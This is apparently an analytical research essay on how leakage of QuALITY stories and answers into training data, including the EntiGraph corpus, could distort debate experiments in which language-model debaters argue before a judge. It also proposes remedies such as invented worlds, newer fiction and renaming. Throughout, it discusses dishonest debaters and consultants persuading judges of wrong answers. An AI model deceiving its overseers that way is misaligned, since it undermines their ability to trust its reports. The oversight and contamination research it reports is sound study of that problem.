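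It may seem odd that a model learns more from discussion that adds no facts than from the story itself. Yang and colleagues explain this with a simplified model in which a story is a set of direct links between entities, and training on the story teaches only those links. Each generated passage picks two entities at random. If a chain of links connects them, the passage teaches direct links from the first entity to all the others on the chain. When any one passage has probability *a* of covering a particular link, the chance that the link is still unlearned after *t* passages is (1 − *a*)^*t*. Combining links with different values of *a* gives

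accuracy ≈ *p* + *C*(1 − Σ *μ*ₖ(1 − *a*ₖ)^*t*).

*p* is the share of all possible links that the story states, *C* reflects the share that a reader could deduce, and *μ*ₖ is the proportion of those links that have probability *a*ₖ. The model learns the frequently covered links early and the others slowly. Accuracy therefore grows quickly at first, then roughly logarithmically, and levels off when no deducible links are left to learn. The formula fits the measured scores closely, but it has enough adjustable parameters to fit many smooth curves.

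GPT-4 Turbo might have added its own knowledge to the passages, but that can't be the whole explanation, because the trained model beat the 51.3% GPT-4 scored without the text. *Continually self-improving AI* describes a further check in which Llama 3.1 8B, a model about as capable as the one in training, wrote 334 million tokens of discussion. Accuracy was lower for a given amount of text, but it rose at the same rate and still ended above GPT-4 Turbo's no-text score. The researchers also read 150 sentences from the original generated text. About half were subjective, and the stories supported 94% of the rest.

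Only 0.24% of the eight-token sequences in the generated text also appear in the corresponding story, and for sixteen-token sequences the figure rounds to zero. A model can evidently learn a lot about a story from text that shares little of its wording. Such a model would probably fail a continuation probe, although nobody seems to have tried one on it.

Corrected for guessing, the improvement from 39.49% to 56.22% is an increase from 19% to 42%. On questions with two options, 42% would correspond to an accuracy of about 71%, well above the 50% assumed in debate experiments. Accuracy on debate questions would probably be lower, because researchers selected harder ones.

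### Summaries from a title and an author

Yang and colleagues also asked for summaries, which leave less room for lucky guesses. They first trained the models to follow instructions, then gave them only a text's title and author. GPT-4 split each summary into separate claims, checked them against the text, and marked which of the true ones were central to it. The researchers compared the counts with those for human-written summaries.

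When asked for more detail, the model trained on the raw texts added false claims and few important true ones. The model trained on discussion added important true claims, with only a small increase in false ones. This suggests that training on the raw texts failed to teach the model the stories, rather than only making it worse at multiple choice. The evidence isn't conclusive, because damage to the model's general ability could also make its summaries worse.

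The model did not always need a title to recall a text. When asked how dentistry in the United States had changed, it drew on a magazine article from the dataset that nobody had mentioned. This example was hand-picked, but it suggests that a debate could also lead a judge to recall a story that nobody names.

### Later recipes and larger models

Other researchers have since trained models on generated text about the same 265 texts. *SPA* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used seven fixed prompts, including ones for key concepts, case studies, a conversation between two readers, and an explanation in the style of a teacher. *Synthetic Mixed Training* (Han, Kim and colleagues, 2026) combined rewritten documents with generated questions and explained answers.

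| Text added to training | Model | Tokens | Accuracy without the story |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Llama 3 8B | 0 | 39.5% |
| The texts themselves, four passes (Yang and colleagues) | Llama 3 8B | 1.3 million | Below 39.5% |
| Discussion of pairs and triplets (Yang and colleagues) | Llama 3 8B | 455 million | 56.2% |
| Seven kinds of rewriting (Tang and colleagues) | Llama 3 8B | 455 million | 57.0% |
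| Questions and rewritten documents (Han and colleagues) | Llama 3.1 8B | 700 million | 68.2% |

The 68.2% is higher than the 65.3% that the untrained Llama 3.1 8B scored when a search system supplied relevant excerpts. For Qwen3 8B, the figures were 70.1% and 69.2%. The generated questions were open-ended and didn't come from QuALITY, but some probably covered the same points as QuALITY's questions.

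The kind of text matters as well as the amount. Tang and colleagues compared their prompts with strategies that a language model had devised for each of five of the texts. Many of the devised strategies left the trained model below its starting score or barely above it. *Synthesize-on-Graph* (2025) describes a method that connects facts across documents, but it did only about as well as EntiGraph on QuALITY. The paper attributes this to each text in QuALITY standing alone, which leaves little to connect.

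Han and colleagues provide some evidence about model size. They trained four Qwen3 models on up to 88 million tokens, about 50 times the length of the original texts, and extrapolated to estimate how much text each would need to match the search system. The largest, with 14 billion parameters, would need 102 times the original length, and the smallest, with 1.7 billion, would need 813 times. Even the largest is small by current standards, and nobody seems to have published the same experiment with a leading model.

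They also found that practice in answering questions helps a model use what it has learned. The model learned more from rewritten stories when it also trained on generated questions about medical records, which are unrelated to science fiction. The model's failure with raw text might therefore reflect trouble using facts as well as storing them. Developers now give their models far more practice at answering questions than Llama 3 8B had, so a current model might learn more from a single copy of a story.

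Training on raw documents can also work well. *ContinuousBench* (2026) tests whether models learn facts from two document collections they have not seen before. On one collection, training on the real documents raised the accuracy of a model with 4 billion parameters from 1.1% to 96.4%. On the other, a set of news, the same model's accuracy rose from 14.1% to 70.4% and was higher for facts that more documents supported. A forgotten magazine story has very little of this support, since usually no other document repeats what happens in it.

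All this supports choosing stories that few people have written about. A small model trained on a copy of a story may still be unable to answer questions about it, and discussion hundreds of times as long as the story clearly helps. But the first finding comes from one 8-billion-parameter model and one training recipe, and larger models seem to need less help.

### Test texts with and without their answers

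None of these experiments trained a model on QuALITY's own questions and answers. In *Investigating Data Contamination for Pre-training Language Models*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2024) compared the two kinds of exposure on other tests. They trained GPT-2-small (124 million parameters) from scratch on 3.3 billion tokens. One version had no test material added to its training data, a second had the texts from the tests added, and a third had each text added along with the test's prompt and the right answer. They trained each version three times and averaged the scores.

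| Test | Nothing added | Texts only | Texts, prompts and answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD: questions about Wikipedia passages (word overlap with the right answer) | 9.07 | 9.78 | 11.45 |
| CNN and Daily Mail: news summaries (word overlap with a reference summary) | 24.76 | 26.84 | 28.80 |
| SST-2: is a text positive or negative? (accuracy) | 48.34% | 54.89% | 51.02% |
| MMLU: exam questions with four options (accuracy) | 22.87% | 23.03% | 23.13% |

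On SQuAD, the closest of these to QuALITY, adding the answers improved the score more than three times as much as adding only the passages, and on the news summaries about twice as much. SST-2 was the exception, and Jiang and colleagues suggest that judging sentiment depends mostly on understanding the text, so the added prompts and answers may have acted as noise. All three SST-2 scores are also fairly close to chance, and the MMLU scores are below the 25% expected from guessing, so it's hard to conclude much from either test.

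On several tests, scores improved until the training data contained about ten copies of the test material, then declined. With 20 copies, some scores were lower than those of the model that had seen none. The researchers warn that this pattern may not hold for other datasets. They also trained GPT-2-large, which has 774 million parameters, on 60 copies with answers. Its score on the news summaries rose from 27.47 to 28.43, but they did not train this model on the texts alone.

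These results probably understate how much a judge that can't see the story could gain from having seen it in training. The news test and SQuAD both supply the text, so earlier exposure to it could add only a little.

### What people have published about the stories since 2021

A newer model may have trained on material derived from QuALITY as well as on the stories.

| Material | Contents | What a model could learn |
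|---|---|---|
| QuALITY's training and development sets (2021) | 4,609 questions with their right answers | Answers, some facts about the stories, and how question writers phrase right answers |
| SQuALITY (2022) | Summaries written by people | Plots |
| Debate transcripts from Michael and colleagues (2023) | Questions, both answers, quotes and arguments | Some scenes, and arguments for wrong answers as well as right ones |
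| EntiGraph corpus (2024) | 455 million tokens of discussion | Plots, motives and relationships |

The EntiGraph corpus undermines the argument that a judge is unlikely to know a story because it is obscure. Yang and colleagues needed obscure texts, but they then published 1.7 million tokens of discussion of each one online. The corpus appears to cover the same training and development texts that the debate experiments drew on. It appeared too late to affect the judges in those experiments, but a judge model trained since then could have seen it. We don't know whether any developer has used it.

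Common filters for test material might not remove the EntiGraph corpus. Jiang and colleagues point out that simple paraphrasing can defeat checks like the one the Llama 2 developers used, which looked for shared sequences of more than ten tokens. The corpus shares almost no sequences that long with the stories, so a developer who wanted to exclude it would probably have to do so by name.

### Comparing public answers with withheld ones

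QuALITY's test set has 2,128 questions on 116 texts. These are online like the rest of the dataset, but the answers are withheld, which offers a way to tell whether a model has memorized answers or only stories. Without the text, a model that remembers only the stories should do about equally well on the test set and on the questions with published answers, but one that has memorized the published answers should do better on the latter.

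Suppose the model's accuracy is *W* on the withheld set and *P* on the public set, and that it has memorized a fraction *r* of the public answers. If the sets are otherwise alike, the memorized answers help only on questions that the model would have got wrong, so

*P* = *W* + *r*(1 − *W*), which gives *r* = (*P* − *W*)/(1 − *W*).

With scores of 60% and 50%, for example, *r* is 20%. The standard error of the difference would be about 1.3 points if every question were independent, and nearly 6 points if the model always got either all of a story's questions right or all of them wrong. Whoever holds the withheld answers would have to do the scoring. Nobody seems to have published this comparison for a current model.

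The biggest problem is that the public and withheld sets are about different stories. If the EntiGraph corpus covers only the public set, a model trained on it would score higher on that set without having seen any of the answers. Llama 3 8B scored 39.49% before that training and 56.22% after it. If those were its withheld and public scores, the formula would give a false estimate that it had memorized 28% of the answers. New questions about the public stories would avoid this, because the model would have had the same exposure to the stories behind both the old and new questions.

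The comparison can also understate the effect of the public answers. Training on QuALITY's public questions helps a model guess answers about other stories, as it did for DeBERTaV3-large. This raises both scores, so it adds little or nothing to the gap between them.

One set may be easier to guess. Researchers could check this with a model whose training cutoff is earlier than QuALITY's release, since any gap in its scores cannot come from training on the dataset. Subtracting that gap from a newer model's gap would give a fairer estimate. The correction would be rough, because an older model that guesses close to chance on both sets may be unable to use the clues that make one of them easier for a stronger model.

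## What a leak does to the measured benefit of debate

A judge who remembers some of the stories will answer more questions correctly, with or without a debate. This can make debate look better or worse than it is, depending on which score experimenters compare the debate score with and whether the debate itself reminds the judge of the story.

### Between guessing and reading

A debate score is easiest to interpret when compared with a no-text baseline and a full-text ceiling. Khan and colleagues measured both for their model judge, which scored 48% without the story, 75.6% after reading debates and 92.5% with the whole story. Debate therefore closed 27.6 points of the 44.5-point gap, or 62%. Consultancy raised the judge's score only to 54%, closing 13% of the gap.

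Khan and colleagues' human judges scored 60% without a transcript, 78% with consultancy and 88% with debate. Khan and colleagues did not test people with the full story, so the ceiling on human scores is a guess. Pang and colleagues' annotators scored 89% on HARD questions when they could read the text, and Khan and colleagues expected people to do at least that well on the more strictly filtered questions in their study. Debate closed 97% of the gap between the score without a transcript and the ceiling if the ceiling is 89%, and 70% if it is 100%.

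Michael and colleagues measured neither the floor nor the ceiling directly. Their judges started near 50/50, so 50% is the obvious floor. For the ceiling, they asked debaters after each debate how correct the official answer was. Debaters called it ambiguous 10% of the time and wrong 3% of the time. Counting half of the ambiguous questions as errors, the researchers put the ceiling at about 92.5%. This matches Khan and colleagues' ceiling only by coincidence, since theirs is a model's test score and this one is based on an estimate of how many questions are flawed.

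| Judges and debaters | No text | Consultancy | Debate | Full text | Share of gap closed by debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Khan and colleagues, model judge, model debaters | 48% | 54% | 75.6% | 92.5% | 62% |
| Khan and colleagues, human judges, model debaters | 60% | 78% | 88% | 89% or more (assumed) | 97% or less |
| Michael and colleagues, human judges, human debaters | 50% (assumed) | 74% | 84% | 92.5% (estimated) | 80% |
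| Michael and colleagues, human judges, GPT-4 debaters | 50% (assumed) | 80% | 78% | 92.5% (estimated) | 66% |

The measured benefit of debate depends on the assumed floor. If Michael and colleagues' judges would have scored 60% in a forced choice, as Khan and colleagues' judges did, the benefit of human debate falls from 34 points to 24, and the share of the gap closed falls from 80% to 74%.

Michael and colleagues also use a measure that needs no assumed floor, because it compares each judge's final probability on the right answer with their opening probability. A judge who goes from 50% to certainty gains one bit of information. Human debates gave judges about 0.09 bits per round over an average of 2.7 rounds, or roughly a quarter of a bit in total. That is much less impressive than closing 80% of the gap, largely because this measure heavily penalizes judges who end up confident in the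 wrong answer. It also handles one kind of leak well, because it gives the debate no credit when a judge is already certain of the right answer at the start.

The last row of the table shows a benefit that came partly from the consultants' behavior. When GPT-4 argued for a wrong answer in a consultancy, judges were right 87% of the time, compared with 74% when it argued for the right one. Michael and colleagues suggest that catching the model in a clumsy lie gave judges a strong signal. A judge can use that signal while learning little about the story, and a no-text baseline can't measure its effect because it involves no consultant.

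### When the judge already knows a fifth of the answers

Suppose that a judge already knows the answers to a share *k* of the questions and gets them right in every condition, while nothing changes on the remaining questions. An accuracy of *a* then becomes

*k* + (1 − *k*)*a*.

Subtracting one accuracy from another cancels the first *k*, so every difference between conditions shrinks by the factor 1 − *k*. The share of the gap that debate closes is one difference divided by another,

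(debate − no text) / (full text − no text),

so the factor cancels and the share stays the same. The table takes Khan and colleagues' model judge as a judge with no leak, then adds knowledge of a random fifth of the answers.

| | No leak | *k* = 20% |
|---|---|---|
| No text | 48.0% | 58.4% |
| Consultancy | 54.0% | 63.2% |
| Debate | 75.6% | 80.5% |
| Full text | 92.5% | 94.0% |
| Gain from debate | 27.6 points | 22.1 points |
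| Share of gap closed | 62% | 62% |

The second judge is more accurate after a debate but benefits less from it. An experimenter who measures the no-text baseline would therefore underestimate how much debate helps a judge with no prior knowledge. One who assumes a 50% baseline instead of measuring it would overestimate the benefit, reporting a gain of 30.5 points.

A leak also makes real differences harder to detect. The 10-point advantage of debate over consultancy in Michael and colleagues' human sessions was only just statistically significant (*p* = 0.04). If their judges had also known a random fifth of the answers, the difference would have shrunk to about 8 points and the *p*-value risen to about 0.08.

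The same formula can remove a known leak from a measured score. If Khan and colleagues' human judges, who scored 60% without a transcript, knew a fifth of the answers and guessed blindly on the rest, their accuracy on the rest would be 50% without a transcript and 85% with a debate, a gain of 35 points instead of the measured 28. But these judges were following hunches, which a good argument can overturn. If the hunches had no effect on verdicts after a debate, the correct baseline would be 50% and the gain would be 38 points. The measured 28 points is probably an underestimate of how much debate helps people on questions they can't guess.

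The share of the gap closed stays constant only if the known questions are typical of the whole set. A judge might be more likely to remember a striking plot twist, which an honest debater could also prove easily. Suppose the judge would have answered every question in the known fifth correctly after a debate, and also with the full text. Knowing the answers in advance raises the no-text score to 58.4% but leaves the debate score at 75.6% and the ceiling at 92.5%, so debate closes only about half of the gap.

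### What happens when nothing is hidden

In Kenton and colleagues' experiments, debate helped all but the weakest judges on hidden-text tasks, though less than reading the text did. On tasks where nothing was hidden, such as mathematics and general exam questions, judges weaker than the debaters did slightly better or no better with debate than when they answered alone. One likely reason is that these judges already knew many of the answers. If a judge knows 60% of the answers and debate raises its accuracy on the rest by 20 percentage points, its overall accuracy rises by only 8 points.

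Comparing debate with consultancy avoids some of this difficulty, since a judge's knowledge raises both scores. Debate beat consultancy on all nine of Kenton and colleagues' tasks. But this comparison is also less demanding. They acknowledge that consultancy is probably a weak competitor, because the consultant argues for the wrong answer half the time.

In a LessWrong discussion of *AGI Safety and Alignment at Google DeepMind*, a 2024 summary of work that includes the debate research, Osaid Nasir asked whether the team had checked that the test questions were not in the models' training data. Nasir was thinking of repeating the experiments with Meta's Llama models. Someone replying for the team doubted that they had checked in any depth, and said that doing so would be hard and did not seem very important, because a leak would affect all the methods they were comparing, hopefully to a similar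 extent.

Nasir suggested that a leak might explain why debate showed no advantage, citing first that it did no better than answering without the article, and then that it did not differ from consultancy. In the paper, however, debate beat answering without the article on the hidden-text tasks, and it beat consultancy everywhere. Nasir's suggestion is reasonable only for the tasks where nothing was hidden.

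The team's representative answered that a leak could not be having a large effect, because no method brought accuracy close to 100%. Some questions must therefore not have been memorized, and the suggested explanation would not apply to those. Nasir accepted this.

The first part of that answer is too strong. A judge who knows 60% of the answers and flips a coin on the rest scores 80%, well short of perfect, yet its knowledge removes 60% of any benefit from debate. The second part is better, because a leak of that size shrinks a real benefit without eliminating it and so can't fully explain a true benefit of zero. It could still hide a modest benefit. Kenton and colleagues sampled 128 questions per task, so for scores around 80% the difference between two independent runs has a standard error of about 5 points. An 8-point gain could easily be missed on one task, although it would be easier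 to detect across several.

Imperfect accuracy doesn't prove that the judge hasn't memorized the answer to a particular question. The judge may fail to recall the story from the question alone, or a debater may persuade it to give up the right answer it remembers. The formula above excludes both possibilities because it assumes that a judge who knows an answer gets it right in every condition.

### Quotes that remind the judge of the story

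A judge that did not recognize the story from the question alone may recognize it from a quote in the debate, such as one about breath that does not fog.

To allow for this, let *k*₀ be the share of answers the judge knows from the bare question and *k*₁ the larger share it knows after reading the quotes. On the remaining questions, let its accuracy be *a* without the text and *d* after a debate. The measured gain is

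(1 − *k*₀)(*d* − *a*) + (*k*₁ − *k*₀)(1 − *d*).

The first term is the real benefit of debate, reduced by what the judge already knew in the no-text baseline. The second is what the judge remembered only after seeing the quotes. It is measured as a benefit of debate, so it makes the gain look larger.

Suppose Khan and colleagues' judge knew none of the answers from the questions alone but remembered a fifth of them once it saw quotes. To reach 75.6% overall, it would need to score 69.5% on the other questions. The real gain from debate would then be 21.5 points, and memory would account for about 6 of the measured 27.6 points. For memory to explain the entire gain, the judge would have to remember the answers to 53% of the questions after seeing quotes.

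Quotes in a debate seem unlikely to have helped the judge much by reminding it of the answers, because consultants quote the story too. If quotes reminded the judge of the answers to a share *m* of the questions, and it did no worse than chance on the rest, its consultancy score would be at least *m* + (1 − *m*)/2. Its actual score was 54%, so *m* is at most 8%. People scored 78% with consultancy, though they almost certainly had no memory of the stories, so the model was, if anything, unusually poor at resisting a dishonest consultant.

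This limit isn't strict, however. Khan and colleagues selected the consultants' most persuasive arguments, and this kind of selection helped dishonest consultants more than honest ones. The judge may therefore have done worse than chance on stories it didn't remember. If it scored 45% on those, *m* could be 16%. A dishonest consultant also has good reason to avoid the passage containing the answer, whereas an honest debater will probably quote it, so debates may remind a judge of more than consultancies do, even with the same number of quoted words.

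Judges see a small but not negligible part of the story. Quotes revealed an average of 3.5% of it, or about 220 tokens, in Michael and colleagues' human debates, and 5.8% in their human consultancies. Nobody seems to have tested whether quotes like these help a model recall the story. One test would be to show a model judge verified quotes from the right story that are irrelevant to the question. If its accuracy rises, the quotes either triggered its memory or supplied useful background. Giving the same quotes to people would help show which.

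A judge can also be tested on existing transcripts. Dan Valentine, a co-author of Khan and colleagues' paper, said in a forum discussion that the team ran its GPT-4 judge on Michael and colleagues' human transcripts. The model was more accurate on debates than on consultancies, and it agreed with the human judges much more often on debates. The paper does not include these results.

Two judges who are both usually right will usually agree, so this agreement doesn't show that GPT-4 was following the arguments. If two judges are each right 84% of the time and err independently, they agree on 73% of questions. If each is right 74% of the time, they agree on 62%. The transcripts that misled the human judges would be a better test. A model that relied on the same arguments should often make the same mistakes, while one that remembered the stories would get many of those questions right. But only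 about 24 debates and 25 consultancies misled the human judges, so a small effect wouldn't be visible, and a model could also get some of those questions right by reading the transcripts better than the humans did.

### When memory outweighs the transcript

A judge that remembers an answer could in principle set the memory aside and decide on the arguments. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) tested something close to this in *Judging Against the Reference*. They asked thirteen language models to grade answers to short factual questions against a reference answer in the prompt, then replaced the reference with a wrong one. If the true answer was the goalkeeper Gianluigi Buffon, the new reference might be another person or even "Paris". With "Paris" as the reference, a judge that followed instructions would mark "Paris" correct and "Buffon" incorrect. A judge that relied entirely on its own knowledge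 would give the opposite grades, and both would be wrong.

With the original references, GPT-4o graded between 88% and 99% of answers correctly, depending on the dataset and the kind of replacement. With the replaced references, its accuracy fell by 27 to 52 percentage points. The judges were especially likely to reject an answer that matched the new reference. To check that this was a conflict with knowledge and not a general failure to follow instructions, the researchers took questions that a judge got wrong and used its wrong answer as the new reference, and the loss of accuracy almost disappeared.

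More capable models were not consistently better, and size made no systematic difference across model families. Neither detailed instructions nor prompts to reason step by step solved the problem. But GPT-5 lost only 0.4 to 12 points, and a version of Qwen3 30B trained to reason before answering lost 2 to 27 points, compared with 13 to 54 for the version without that training. A recent reasoning model may therefore be much better than the models used as judges in 2024 at setting aside what it knows.

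A debate gives the judge less reason to set aside what it remembers. Lee and colleagues' judges had to contradict an explicit reference to follow their own knowledge. In a debate, one side always defends the right answer, so a judge who remembers it can choose that side without contradicting its instructions. However, the judges in the grading experiment knew facts about the real world and resisted the replacement more when it was a famous person. Their knowledge of an obscure magazine story would probably be weaker and easier to override.

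Correct memories raise the judge's score, but a model can also misremember. Suppose the judge has mixed up two stories about rescue ships and wrongly recalls that Dr. Venn stayed behind because she had the fever. It might then choose option (d) even after the honest debater quotes the passage about the crew's breath. Debate would look less effective than it is, because the judge relied on its false memory instead of the debate.

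Debate can also lead the judge to abandon a correct answer it already knows. According to Valentine, when Khan and colleagues hid no text and used GPT-4 as both judge and debater, the transcript seemed to add noise, which mostly lowered accuracy on tasks where the judge already did very well alone. If the judge abandons a fraction *e* of the answers it knows, the overall gain falls by a further *ke*. With *k* at 20% and *e* at 15%, the 22.1-point gain in the earlier example becomes 19.1.

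Kenton and colleagues found some indirect evidence of which tendency is stronger. In one version of consultancy, they let the consultant choose which answer to defend, and judges were equally convinced whether it chose the right or the wrong one. A judge that used its own memory should have been harder to convince of the wrong answers. But strong consultants presumably choose wrongly on the harder questions, where a weaker judge is also least likely to know the answer. Some judges may therefore still have used memory on the easier ones.

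### Comparing debaters instead of scores

Khan and colleagues' other main finding is less vulnerable to a leak. They ranked debaters by their win rate against one another and found that better debaters led the judge to more accurate verdicts, whereas more persuasive consultants made the judge less accurate. A fixed set of remembered answers would weaken both trends, but it could not make accuracy rise in one case and fall in the other, so the transcripts must have been influencing the verdicts.

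A leak would still distort the rankings by making strong and weak debaters look more alike. Each pair of debaters argued each question twice, swapping sides in between. If the judge knows the answer, whoever defends it wins, so each debater wins once. If the judge knows the answers to a fraction *k* of the questions, a debater who would otherwise win a fraction *w* of its matches wins *k*/2 + (1 − *k*)*w*. With *k* at 20%, a 70% win rate becomes 66%.

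The effect on the case for debate itself is more serious. Debaters were more persuasive when they defended the right answer, which Khan and colleagues took as a sign that telling the truth is easier than lying in these debates. A judge with a good memory would produce the same advantage even if true and false arguments were equally convincing. If it knew a fifth of the answers and otherwise split its verdicts evenly, the honest side would win 60% of the time. On the Elo scale, which Khan and colleagues borrowed from chess to rate debaters, that is an advantage of about 70 points:

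400 log₁₀(0.6/0.4) ≈ 70.

However, a fixed leak can't easily explain why this advantage grew as debaters became more persuasive. The leak may have grown too, if better debaters chose quotes that were more likely to remind the judge of the story.

More recent work on QuALITY still relies on comparisons of this kind. *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization* evolves written instructions for debaters, keeping either those that win debates or those that help the judge find the truth. Its baseline is a different way of generating instructions, and the paper does not appear to report how well the judge does without a debate.

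The main result is that selecting for persuasion led to a smaller drop in accuracy, by up to 13.94 percentage points, between the questions used for selection and new ones. Some of the experiments used only three, five or ten questions in each set, which makes an uneven leak likely. Suppose the judge remembers the answers to three of ten selection questions but none of the ten new ones, and scores 70% on everything else. Its accuracy drops from 79% on the selection questions to 70% on the new ones, even if the instructions work equally well on both. The comparison between the two kinds of selection is safer, because the drop would affect both. A no-text run would reveal at least the memories that the bare questions trigger, and would take only one short prompt per question.

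## Stories and tests that a judge cannot answer from memory

Experimenters who want a cleaner test than QuALITY can change the story, the questions or the judge. Most of these changes close only some of the four routes for a leak.

| Remedy | Wording of the options | Plausibility | Memory of the story | Memory of the answer | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented worlds | Open | Open | Closed | Closed | Short, thin texts |
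| Fiction newer than the judge | Open | Open | Closed for now | Closed for now | Constant replacement |
| Changed names | Open | Open | Partly closed | Partly closed | Little, but also little protection |
| Altered plots, paired with the originals | Cancels out | Cancels out | Cancels out | Cancels out | Rewriting and rechecking every story |
| Dropping questions that models answer without the text | Partly closed | Partly closed | Partly closed | Partly closed | Many good questions lost |
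| Judge with an older training cutoff | Open | Open | Closed | Closed | A weaker judge |
| Human judges | Open | Open | Almost closed | Almost closed | Slow, with few questions per judge |

### Invented worlds

The surest way to keep a text out of a model's training data is to write it after training has ended. For a 2026 debate experiment, one experimenter had Claude Opus 4.6 write page-length descriptions of three fictional continents, covering their governments, history and unresolved problems. The experimenter then generated 106 questions meant to require several facts and leave some room for doubt. Each question had a right answer and a plausible wrong one.

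Two copies of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B read the description and argued for three rounds. The judge, either the same model or the much smaller Llama 3 8B, saw only the debate. It could also ask an "oracle", another copy of the 70B model that had the description, a limited number of questions about whether the text supported a particular claim. The oracle replied yes, no or not addressed. The table gives the share of debates that the dishonest side won.

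| Judge | No queries | 1 query | 2 queries | 5 queries | 20 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1.9% | 8.8% | 9.4% | 5.3% | 0.0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 18.6% | 21.4% | 26.1% | 23.0% | not run |

Each figure is based on 318 debates, except the last in the top row, which is based on 39. Oddly, a few queries made both judges worse. About 60% of the larger judge's new mistakes happened because the oracle rejected a true or nearly true claim by the honest debater. About 80% of the smaller judge's new mistakes followed a query that confirmed a true but irrelevant claim by the dishonest debater.

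For anyone worried about leaks, the larger judge's 1.9% error rate is more puzzling. The worlds were new, so the judge could not have answered from memory, and it had no way to check the debaters' claims. It was still right 98.1% of the time, while Khan and colleagues' model judge scored 75.6% on QuALITY with verified quotes to help it. The honest debaters may have had much better arguments, but the answers themselves may also have revealed which one was right. One question asks whether a blockade strengthened or weakened a state relative to its rival. The right answer cites iron output overtaking earlier bronze output by Year 6 and the rival losing 60% of its toll revenue, while the wrong answer contains no figures. The published results include no run in which the judge saw the question and answers without a debate, so nobody can tell how much this mattered.

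A page is also very little text to argue about. On a page of 3,000 characters, Michael and colleagues' quoting allowance would reveal about 17% of the text per round, or half in three rounds, compared with 1.8% per round for an average QuALITY story. Descriptions tend to state causes outright, whereas stories often leave readers to work out why a character acted. Page-length worlds are therefore useful for checking whether memory affects a result, but a poor substitute for stories.

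A model could write longer stories cheaply, but people would still have to read them and confirm the answers. Having annotators do this was the expensive part of QuALITY. Invented texts can also stop working as tests once later models have trained on them. The experimenter posted the code and the debate transcripts online, where developers of later models may collect them for training.

### Fiction newer than the judge

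Newly published fiction is richer than a one-page world, and the tester doesn't have to write it. *One Thousand and One Pairs* (Karpinska, Thai and colleagues, 2024) used it to build NoCha, a dataset of 1,001 pairs of claims about 67 books, with 33 from 2023, 30 from 2024 and four classics. Each pair has a true claim and a false one that differ only in their account of the same event or character. A model reads the whole book and judges each claim separately. It gets credit for a pair only if it labels both claims correctly, so random answers score 25%. GPT-4o did best, with 55.8%, while people labelled about 97% of individual claims correctly.

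Reading a novel takes at least eight to ten hours, so paying people to read novels for such a dataset would be very expensive. Karpinska and colleagues instead recruited people who had already read new novels and paid most of them $3 to $5 per pair of claims. The annotation cost $3,330 in total. The team also had to buy the books, and two of the researchers each spent about 160 hours on the claims.

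The protection did not last long. Llama 3.1, which Meta released the month after the paper appeared, has a training cutoff of December 2023, so its training data could include nearly all of the 2023 books. The leading models of late 2026 presumably have cutoffs later than every book in the original set. The recruits had chosen the books themselves, which favors popular titles, and the list includes bestsellers such as *Fourth Wing* and *Yellowface*. Once a model's cutoff passes such a book, the model may recall its plot better than that of a forgotten magazine story. Karpinska and colleagues therefore promised to keep adding new books, and had added about ten by the time they published.

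They released only the claims about the classics, partly because the other books are under copyright and partly to stop developers from training on the remaining claims. This makes it hard for others to repeat the experiment. Two of Google's Gemini models refused to answer in about 48% of cases, possibly also because of copyright, and a model can't serve as a debater when it refuses to read the story.

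Keeping a test's answers private does little to stop a judge from answering from memory if the story is familiar. *NovelQA* uses 65 novels from Project Gutenberg and 24 purchased copyrighted novels, and keeps its test answers private. But the novels are well known, and GPT-4 answered most of the multiple-choice questions without being given the text.

NoCha's books average 127,000 tokens, about 25 times as long as a QuALITY text. Recent short stories would be a closer match for debate experiments. The stories in Uche Okonkwo's *A Kind of Madness* (2024), one of the collections in NoCha, range from about 1,800 to 12,800 tokens.

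A small set of new texts can also serve as a control for a larger set of old ones. *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal) used this kind of control in mathematics. The models kept reaching right answers through nonsensical steps, possibly because of memorization. The same thing happened on olympiad problems released in the previous few months, so memorization could not be the whole explanation.

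For fiction, researchers could write questions about pairs of books by the same author, like those Cooper and colleagues used to test recitation. But one of those pairs, Suzanne Collins's *The Hunger Games* (2008) and *Sunrise on the Reaping* (2025), comes from a single series, so knowing the characters from the first book may help a judge guess about the second. Unconnected stories would be safer.

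### Why new text does not stop guessing

A newly written story only prevents the judge from answering from memory. Even if someone wrote the story of Dr. Venn tomorrow, the judge could infer just as much from the wording and plausibility of the answer options.

Moskvichev and Mai (2023), in *NarrativeXL*, measured how often a model could answer questions about a book from the options alone. They had GPT-3.5 summarize the scenes of 1,500 Gutenberg books, then wrote questions asking which of several scenes had occurred. For some wrong options, GPT-3.5 kept the setting of a real scene but invented different events. BERT, a small language model, was trained on the options alone and chose correctly 52.4% of the time, compared with 16.7% by chance. After the usual correction for guessing, its score was 43%. They suspect that the scenes GPT-3.5 invented have a recognizable style or tend toward particular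 topics. The same would presumably happen with a brand-new book.

They avoided this problem in their other questions by using accurate summaries of other scenes as wrong options. Some summarize scenes from other books, with the names changed to match, and others summarize scenes the reader has not reached yet. The same process produced every option, so style should not reveal the right answer. Debate experimenters could borrow this method for questions about what happened, though it would be harder to use for questions about motives. NoCha's paired claims are another way to keep the wording similar.

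It is harder to stop a judge from guessing answers based on plausibility. On NoCha, closed models averaged 56.4% on historical fiction, 46.8% on contemporary fiction and 38.8% on speculative fiction, which includes science fiction and fantasy. Karpinska and colleagues suggest that models can rely more on background knowledge when a book is set in the real world. This evidence is indirect, because the models were given the whole book and some claims may have been harder than others, but it is still a reason to prefer science fiction or fantasy when choosing new books.

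### Changed names

Changing the names in an old story is far easier than finding a new one. For *∞Bench*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024) had annotators replace the prominent names in each novel, such as those of the main characters, with unrelated ones. They made the same replacements in the questions and answers. Moskvichev and Mai used software to find and replace character names throughout each book, and they also removed titles and authors' names.

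When Karpinska and colleagues showed GPT-4 Turbo excerpts from the altered ∞Bench novels, it identified the original books and the changed names. Zhang and colleagues had taken the novels from SparkNotes and CliffsNotes, websites that publish study guides, so the books were probably easy to recognize. An obscure story might be harder to identify.

Renaming could make a leak more misleading in a debate. The judge may drop to chance on the no-text baseline but still recall the story from the debaters' quotes, which differ from the original only in the names.

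There is weak evidence for renaming. Moskvichev and Mai asked GPT-4 to correct summaries that contained false events. Without the book, its corrections overlapped with the true summaries slightly less than the uncorrected versions did (0.512 against 0.522, on a scale where 1 is perfect). When it was given the relevant scene, its corrections scored 0.576. GPT-4 either did not know these books or could not use what it knew. The experiment can't show whether renaming made the difference.

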